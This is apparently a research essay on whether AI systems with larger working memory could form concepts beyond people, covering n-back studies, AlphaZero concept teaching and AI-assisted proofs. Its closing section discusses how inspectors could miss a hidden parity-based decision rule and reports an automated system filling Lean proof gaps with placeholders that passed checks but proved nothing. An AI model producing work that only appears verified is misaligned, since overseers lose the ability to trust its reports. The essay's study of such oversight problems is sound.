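The early tests borrowed tasks from psychology. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023), Gong and colleagues used the n-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that they found a limit in GPT-3.5 strikingly similar to the human one, and that rewording the instructions did not remove it. In 2024, Campbell and colleagues tested models that process both images and text, including GPT-4V. The models made binding errors; an example would be reporting a green triangle in a picture of a green square and a red triangle. Frankland and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, say the limits were as strict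 as those of people who have to respond at a glance, and count this as evidence for their theory.

### Why models fail at n-back

A similar limit could have a different cause, so it helps to look inside the models. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, did this with 15 openly available models of up to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. All of them got worse as *n* increased, and they were especially likely to report a false match when a letter had appeared at nearly the right distance. In the 2-back task, they did so for 79% of letters that had appeared one or three places earlier, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters.

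Blurred attention does not seem to be the main reason the models missed true matches. When they missed one, the parts of the attention mechanism that mattered most had usually picked out the right letter. They gave more weight to one of its neighbours in only 7% to 16% of cases, and sharpening the attention made little difference.

Gong then partly erased the identity of every letter inside the model except the right one. This improved performance in 42 of 43 cases. The largest model did better at 3-back with this change than it did at 2-back without it. The model had kept the letters, but the others interfered when it used the right one to reach its answer.

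This is good evidence that interference limits these models, as Frankland's theory predicts. It does not show that generalizing requires this interference, because Gong did not test whether models with less interference generalize worse. Gong also trained small networks only on n-back, and those with two layers of attention performed no worse as *n* increased, so the limit is not inherent to attention. This result is compatible with the trade-off, since a network trained on one task has little need to generalize to others.

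Nurisso and colleagues tested the trade-off more directly. They trained an image-recognition network both to identify bird species and to judge which of two species was more closely related to a third. The more weight the training gave to relatedness, the better the network became at judging it and the worse at identifying species. With large language models and vision-language models, they found only that judgements of similarity became unreliable over long distances. For example, language models had trouble saying which of two people was born closer to a certain year if that year was far from both births. Whether these models also face the trade-off is still unknown.

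### What the models of 2025 and 2026 can do

Newer models do much better on some of these tests. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for working memory with text. GPT-5 scored 25 out of 100 with images and 50 on tasks that combine different kinds of material, while GPT-4 scored 0 on both.

The next generation improved further. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tests spatial working memory by having models search boxes for hidden tokens. On the version that took the most guesses, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.27 out of 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.48 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.96. If such models have a fixed limit on what they can keep track of, this test is no longer hard enough to reveal it. But the scores do not show whether Gemini 3 Pro can hold more at once or is better at working through the search step by step.

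Smaller models still struggle when they have to answer immediately. In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models of up to 32 billion parameters an n-back task with positions on a grid. The models did worse when the grid was an image than when it was text. In the 2-back and 3-back versions, several scored close to chance, and an analysis of two of them suggested that they were comparing each position with the previous one instead of the one two or three steps back. The low scores may therefore be partly due to models doing the wrong task rather than having a small working memory.

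Larger language models can hold more in working memory, but not always. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of names, each paired with a task, followed by distracting text, then asked for one name's task. They measured how long the list could be before accuracy fell halfway to chance. Among models of up to three billion parameters, this length grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.82, so a model twice the size could manage about 1.8 times as many pairs. But training may matter as much as size. In the Pythia family, the length stayed between three and six pairs as the models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while a Qwen model with only three billion parameters reached the test's maximum of 24.

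Other results seem to put the limit close to the human one. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that models' performance collapses when a piece of writing must satisfy five or six constraints at once. It notes the resemblance to Miller's and Cowan's numbers but does not claim that the cause is the same. The resemblance may mean little, because the models met even a single easy constraint only 70% to 85% of the time. A model with no capacity limit that met each constraint independently at that rate would satisfy all six only 12% to 38% of the time.

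*Instruction Capacity* describes a test of 20 models in which the best followed 340 of 500 instructions (68%). The model did not have to relate the instructions to one another, so this is closer to following a long checklist than to holding 340 things in mind.

### What each explanation predicts about a larger memory

If energy, noise or rhythm limits working memory, a brain-like system on computer chips could overcome the limit by using more power, representing each item with more simulated neurons, or running on a different rhythm. Its capacity should then grow with the resources, and nothing else should get worse.

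If Frankland and colleagues are right, a system that keeps more items distinct should be worse at generalizing, provided the rest of its design stays the same. It might hold 40 colours at once but fail to apply what it has learnt about red berries to orange ones. People with a larger working memory tend to do better on unfamiliar problems, not worse. This may still fit the prediction, because the trade-off applies to a fixed amount of resources and some people may have more.

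This also suggests that an engineer could get around the limit by choosing longer codes in advance. Frankland and colleagues keep the length of the codes fixed because a person cannot develop longer ones in the few seconds that a task allows. The type of network they used to model binding can store about 14 unrelated patterns for every 100 neurons, so a network ten times the size can store about ten times as many. It can store fewer patterns if they are similar, but the number still grows with the size of the network. An engineer could also give each item its own address, although a system that found everything by address would be less like a brain.

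Soni and Frank's model predicts that adding stores will help little until the system learns to use them. A system with 40 stores might mix up their contents and at first do no better than a system with four. A better learning rule, more training or more chunking would fix this. The extra stores would not necessarily make the system worse at generalizing.

Researchers could test these predictions by training brain-like networks that are identical except for having four, eight or 40 stores. If the networks with more stores keep more items apart but handle new combinations worse, that would support the trade-off. If they do no better until they have a different learning rule, the problem is learning. If they do better at both from the start, the human limit was probably due to hardware. More than one explanation could be right, in which case removing one limit would still leave another.

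## Would an AGI with a larger working memory form concepts beyond people?

Suppose engineers overcome these obstacles and build a brain-like AGI that can hold 40 chunks at once and has learnt to use them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses such minds in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. He warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM, but he expects better hardware to make larger working memories possible. He thinks minds that have them might "intuitively grasp complex relationships" that people can handle only by slow calculation.

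Bostrom calls a mind a "quality superintelligence" if it can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, whether or not it is faster. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary for an online group reading his book, he also thinks a mind that is merely fast could eventually lead to one of this kind, and so do the same work indirectly. His claim about working memory is therefore about what a mind can grasp directly.

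### Is it more than a sheet of paper?

A member of the reading group doubted that machines would clearly have this advantage. If working memory only stores ideas, people can already extend it with paper, although paper could be better integrated with their thinking. If working memory also involves actively combining ideas, we need a reason to think machines would combine them better. Better hardware is not enough of a reason, because nobody is sure why human working memory is so small.

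The time needed to compare ideas also grows quickly with the number compared at once. Forty facts form 780 pairs. A person with the facts on paper could check every pair in 26 minutes at two seconds each, so a larger memory adds little if the important relations connect only two facts. But 40 facts also form about 848 million groups of ten, which would take nearly 54 years at the same rate, and nobody can relate ten facts in two seconds. A mind that held all 40 might notice a relation among ten of them that a person with paper would never find. It could hardly try every group either, so it would need some way to recognize the right ten, much as a chess master recognizes a familiar pattern without searching for it.

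### A regularity with ten variables

The best candidate for a concept beyond people is a useful regularity in which, say, ten variables interact, with no good way to chunk them and no short rule for handling them one at a time. The regularity has to be true of the world, a learner has to be able to discover it from limited data, and it must not be reducible to smaller relations. Each condition is easy to meet alone, but they tend to conflict.

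Suppose a disease depends on ten symptoms, each present or absent, and the table of 1,024 combinations has no pattern. Each patient then reveals only one row of the table. If all combinations are equally common, a hospital has to see about 7,700 patients on average before every row has come up. That is feasible, but a larger working memory would hardly help, because even one with room for 40 chunks could not hold 1,024 unrelated outcomes. With 40 symptoms, the table would have over a trillion rows, and no mind could see enough patients to learn it.

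To learn from limited data, a mind therefore needs regularities it can describe briefly. Suppose a learner considers 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, enough to include every rule that takes exactly 100 bits to describe. A standard result in learning theory implies that after about 1,450 random cases, the learner can be 95% confident that any of these rules that fits them all will be wrong on fewer than 5% of new cases. Each additional bit of description requires about 14 more cases, however many variables there are.

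People can often work through a rule that has a short description. For example, a formula might use each of ten variables once and combine two values at a time. A person who has the formula on paper and does the steps in the right order never has to keep more than four values in mind. But a rule may be short only in the learner's own language, which could contain ideas that people lack. A short rule can also have consequences that take a very long time to work out.

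A lake might contain ten species, each of which affects how fast the others grow. A standard model in ecology needs one growth rate for each species and one number for the effect of each species on each, including itself, which makes 110 numbers. A few hundred good observations might be enough to estimate them. A biologist can then use a computer to calculate, day by day, which species would die out if one were removed. But unless the species fall into groups that interact only weakly with each other, the biologist cannot see the answer by thinking about ten populations and 45 pairs of species at once. A mind that could hold them all in working memory might learn to recognize kinds of balance among ten species at a glance. Bostrom seems to have meant this sort of grasp.

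However, a system that seems impossible to split may only need different variables. For two of the species, perch and roach, the surplus is how far each is above its usual number. If each species' surplus tomorrow is 0.6 times its own surplus today plus 0.3 times the other's, a surplus of 100 perch and no roach becomes 60 and 30 the next day, then 45 and 36. Neither surplus can be predicted without the other. But the sum of the two always shrinks by 10% a day, from 100 to 90 to 81, and the difference by 70%, from 100 to 30 to 9, so a person can follow the sum and the difference separately.

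When the populations of ten fish species are close to a balance, mathematicians can nearly always replace them with ten weighted sums that grow or shrink independently, except that some come in linked pairs that oscillate. But these sums may mean nothing to a biologist, and the method fails for large disturbances, such as the loss of a species.

Changing the variables a person has to control can make a task manageable. Wolfram observes that people learnt to fly helicopters but never managed quadcopters until digital controllers took over most of the work, because there was too much to control at once. The total speed of a quadcopter's four rotors controls its height, and the differences between their speeds control how it tilts and turns. The pilot chooses the height, tilt and turning, and the controller works out the four speeds.

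The three conditions can therefore hold together, at least for the variables people know. Showing that no better variables exist is much harder. Parity also looks impossible to split until someone thinks of tracking whether the count so far is odd or even. The lake is a reason to take Bostrom's suggestion seriously, but it is not an example of a concept that will always be beyond people.

### Would more memory mean fewer chunks?

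A small working memory may help a mind to form good concepts. In 2017, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed the "consciousness prior", in which a learner selects only a few elements at a time for conscious thought. The learner therefore assumes that each useful fact about high-level concepts relates only a few of them, as a sentence does. "A dropped glass breaks" leaves out almost everything about the situation, but it is usually true. A learner with this restriction has to find concepts, such as "glass" and "break", that make short, reliable statements possible.

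A larger memory might weaken this pressure and give an AGI fewer chunks instead of deeper ideas. People need the concepts of speed and acceleration to learn that force equals mass times acceleration, because without those concepts the law relates seven variables. An AGI that held 40 chunks could learn the relation among all seven directly. It would predict forces correctly, but it might never form the concept of speed, which people also use to think about journey times and braking distances.

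But limited data also favours reusable concepts. Suppose that each of the six variables that determine the force can take ten values. A learner that treats the law as one relation has a million combinations to cover. If it builds the law in stages and rounds each result to one of ten values, it has 100 combinations of distance and time for speed, 1,000 of two speeds and an interval for acceleration, and 100 of mass and acceleration for force, or 1,200 in all. An AGI with unlimited working memory would therefore still have good reason to form the concept of speed. That reason would be weakest where data is plentiful, as in a game that a program can play against itself millions of times. The risk that an AGI with a larger memory would form fewer chunks is real but limited, and it adds to the earlier doubts about whether such an AGI would generalize well or learn to use its extra stores.

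Wolfram expects bigger brains mainly to have more concepts. A human language has roughly 30,000 common words, while he thinks today's artificial networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no word in any language. A bigger brain could use single words where people need phrases. Its language would be faster but more rigid, and would take longer to learn. A larger working memory would also let it follow more deeply nested phrases, so the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog might be easy.

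He also thinks that a bigger brain could reach higher levels of mathematical abstraction, continuing the progression from numbers to functions to spaces of functions. But in his experience, most higher abstractions do not feel "structurally different" once he understands them, because the same patterns of reasoning apply to new objects. He allows for exceptions, such as his own discovery that very simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour. However, his experience is a biased sample, because it includes only abstractions he has understood. If some abstractions require holding ten related parts in mind at once, his sample would not include them.

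### Alien and natural abstractions

Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, expected AI systems to eventually form concepts that are strange to people. Evan Hubinger described his views in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), while stressing that this was his own interpretation. Olah thought that very simple models are easy to understand, and that somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. He thought better models have clearer concepts, and had found, for example, that the image-recognition network InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He conjectured that this trend would continue until about human level, after which models would use "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

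The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that an AGI's concepts would be less strange to people. John Wentworth, the AI alignment researcher who proposed it, observes that most details of a thing do not matter far away from it. A kilogram of hot water contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, but a person can predict how much it will warm a room from little more than its mass and temperature. Wentworth argues that science could not work as it does unless such short summaries were common. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds will arrive at approximately the same ones.

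Even if Wentworth is right, the summaries may not fit into human working memory. A summary of 40 numbers is tiny compared with a description of 10²⁵ molecules, but it is far more than a person can hold at once. The hypothesis suggests that an AGI would share many human concepts, but leaves open whether it would also have concepts too large for people to hold in mind.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when systems converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position in between, and compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. On that view, systems can converge on the same concepts but diverge when their architecture or training changes. A tenfold increase in working memory might be such a change.

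Studies of trained networks have since found a good deal of overlap with human concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues still found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022).

Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes a small network that learnt arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 6 is 3. The network learnt to treat addition as rotation round a circle, using Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. Mathematicians have used Fourier transforms for two centuries, but nobody had given them to the network. Park emphasizes that researchers could decode the network only because they already knew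 this mathematics. The result supports convergence, but it also shows that a concept can look alien because the reader has not learnt the relevant mathematics.

### What grandmasters learnt from AlphaZero

AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, so it may have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find some of these concepts and teach them to people. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared AlphaZero's planned moves with worse plans from its search, and looked for a direction in which the activity was consistently higher for the better plan.

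Schut and colleagues first tested whether each candidate concept could help an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because they were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both stages.

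Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Altogether they solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

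In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king just enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Chess players already know each of these ideas, but the combination was new. After studying this concept, the grandmaster's puzzle score rose from zero to two out of four.

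The study is encouraging but small. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, described AlphaZero's new knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That goes further than the results, because the researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, a method that would have discarded the concepts hardest to teach.

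It is also unclear how much the players grasped. Schut and colleagues found it hard to state exactly what the puzzles for a concept had in common, so a grandmaster may have learnt to find the moves without being able to explain the idea behind them.

### How mathematicians digest results from AI

Mathematics is a harder test, because a mathematician wants to know why a result is true. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. This is close to using a concept as a chunk whose parts you can recover.

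In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians worked through the proof and published a shorter, simpler version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They found part of the model's argument unnecessarily subtle because it used many prime numbers where one was enough.

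One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint for this proof would be to look for a counterexample. That hint takes about one bit, but it is surprising because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Another hint would be to use a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems instead of just one. Gowers thinks experts would need few hints. By this measure, the proof was hard to find but not too large for a human mind. A proof that no one could digest would need a very long list of hints, even for experts.

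On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that he credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. The conjecture is that if a function built from addition and multiplication never gives two nearby inputs the same output, it never gives any two inputs the same output. The counterexample is a function that turns three numbers into three others and gives three different inputs the same output. Anyone can check this in minutes, but the formula looks like an unlikely coincidence, because more than a thousand terms have to cancel for it to work.

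The mathematician Terence Tao explained most of the miracle within about a day, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He divided the problem into three properties that he could build separately. The underlying operation is to multiply a linear expression by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. For example, (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) is the product of

- *x* − 1 and *x*² − 5*x* + 6,
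- *x* − 2 and *x*² − 4*x* + 3, or
- *x* − 3 and *x*² − 3*x* + 2.

So three different inputs have the same output, but they are far apart. A small change to the first pair moves the root of its linear part slightly away from 1, and cannot move it to 2 or 3. Nearby pairs therefore always have different products, apart from rescaling, which Tao removes with an extra condition.

The remaining property is that the inputs must form an ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao restricts the inputs to a carefully chosen slice and shows by calculation that this works, but he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses some simple properties to explain which terms appear in the formula, but it doesn't explain the numbers in front of them. Mathematicians can thus use the counterexample, check it and explain most of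 it in parts, but they still understand one part only as a calculation.

These cases do not test the effect of a larger working memory, because nobody varied how much either system could hold at once. AlphaZero takes in the whole board at once and searches through huge numbers of continuations. Schut and colleagues suggest that its play differs from people's partly because it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more easily between sides of the board. In mathematics, the nine authors credit the model's patience and very wide knowledge, and its proof relied on ideas already in the literature.

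Researchers could adapt Schut's teaching method to test this. They could train a brain-like network with 40 working memory stores, extract its concepts and try to teach them to an otherwise identical network with four. If the smaller network learnt them all, given enough time and an external memory to write in, a larger working memory would seem to affect mainly speed. If it could never learn some of them, that would be the first real evidence for Bostrom's suggestion, and researchers could then test whether people fail to learn the same ones.

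### Reading the thoughts of such a system

If a larger memory mainly brings more concepts and deeper nesting, reading an AGI's thoughts would be like learning the jargon of a huge technical field. Olah thought researchers might one day translate a neural network into readable computer code, though it could be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Nobody holds the whole kernel in mind, but programmers can read any part of it and look up what the other parts do.

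An AGI with fewer chunks would be harder to read for a different reason. It might relate seven raw measurements to one another where a physicist would mention only mass and acceleration. The reader would have to supply the missing concepts, and might then explain what the system knows better than the system could.

If the AGI did have concepts like the kinds of balance in the lake, people could still name them and use the names in plans. They could ask which species are involved, unpack the 110 numbers and test the AGI's predictions on a computer, one case at a time. They would probably be slower to notice when a new situation did not fit the concept, because they would have to run the calculation.

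How well people can check a concept in parts depends on which parts they choose. Suppose an AGI approves a request whenever an odd number of ten conditions hold, and each condition holds half the time, independently of the others. An inspector who studied the conditions in groups of up to nine would find no connection with the decision, even though all ten together determine it.

Park proposes that AI systems state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a computer can check. He accepts that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer the wrong question. The check itself can also go wrong. When one team used an automated system to translate the unit distance disproof into the proof-checking language Lean, the system filled gaps in the underlying number theory with placeholders that passed the software's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation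 by openly assuming the two deepest results it needed, so readers at least know which parts they are taking on trust.
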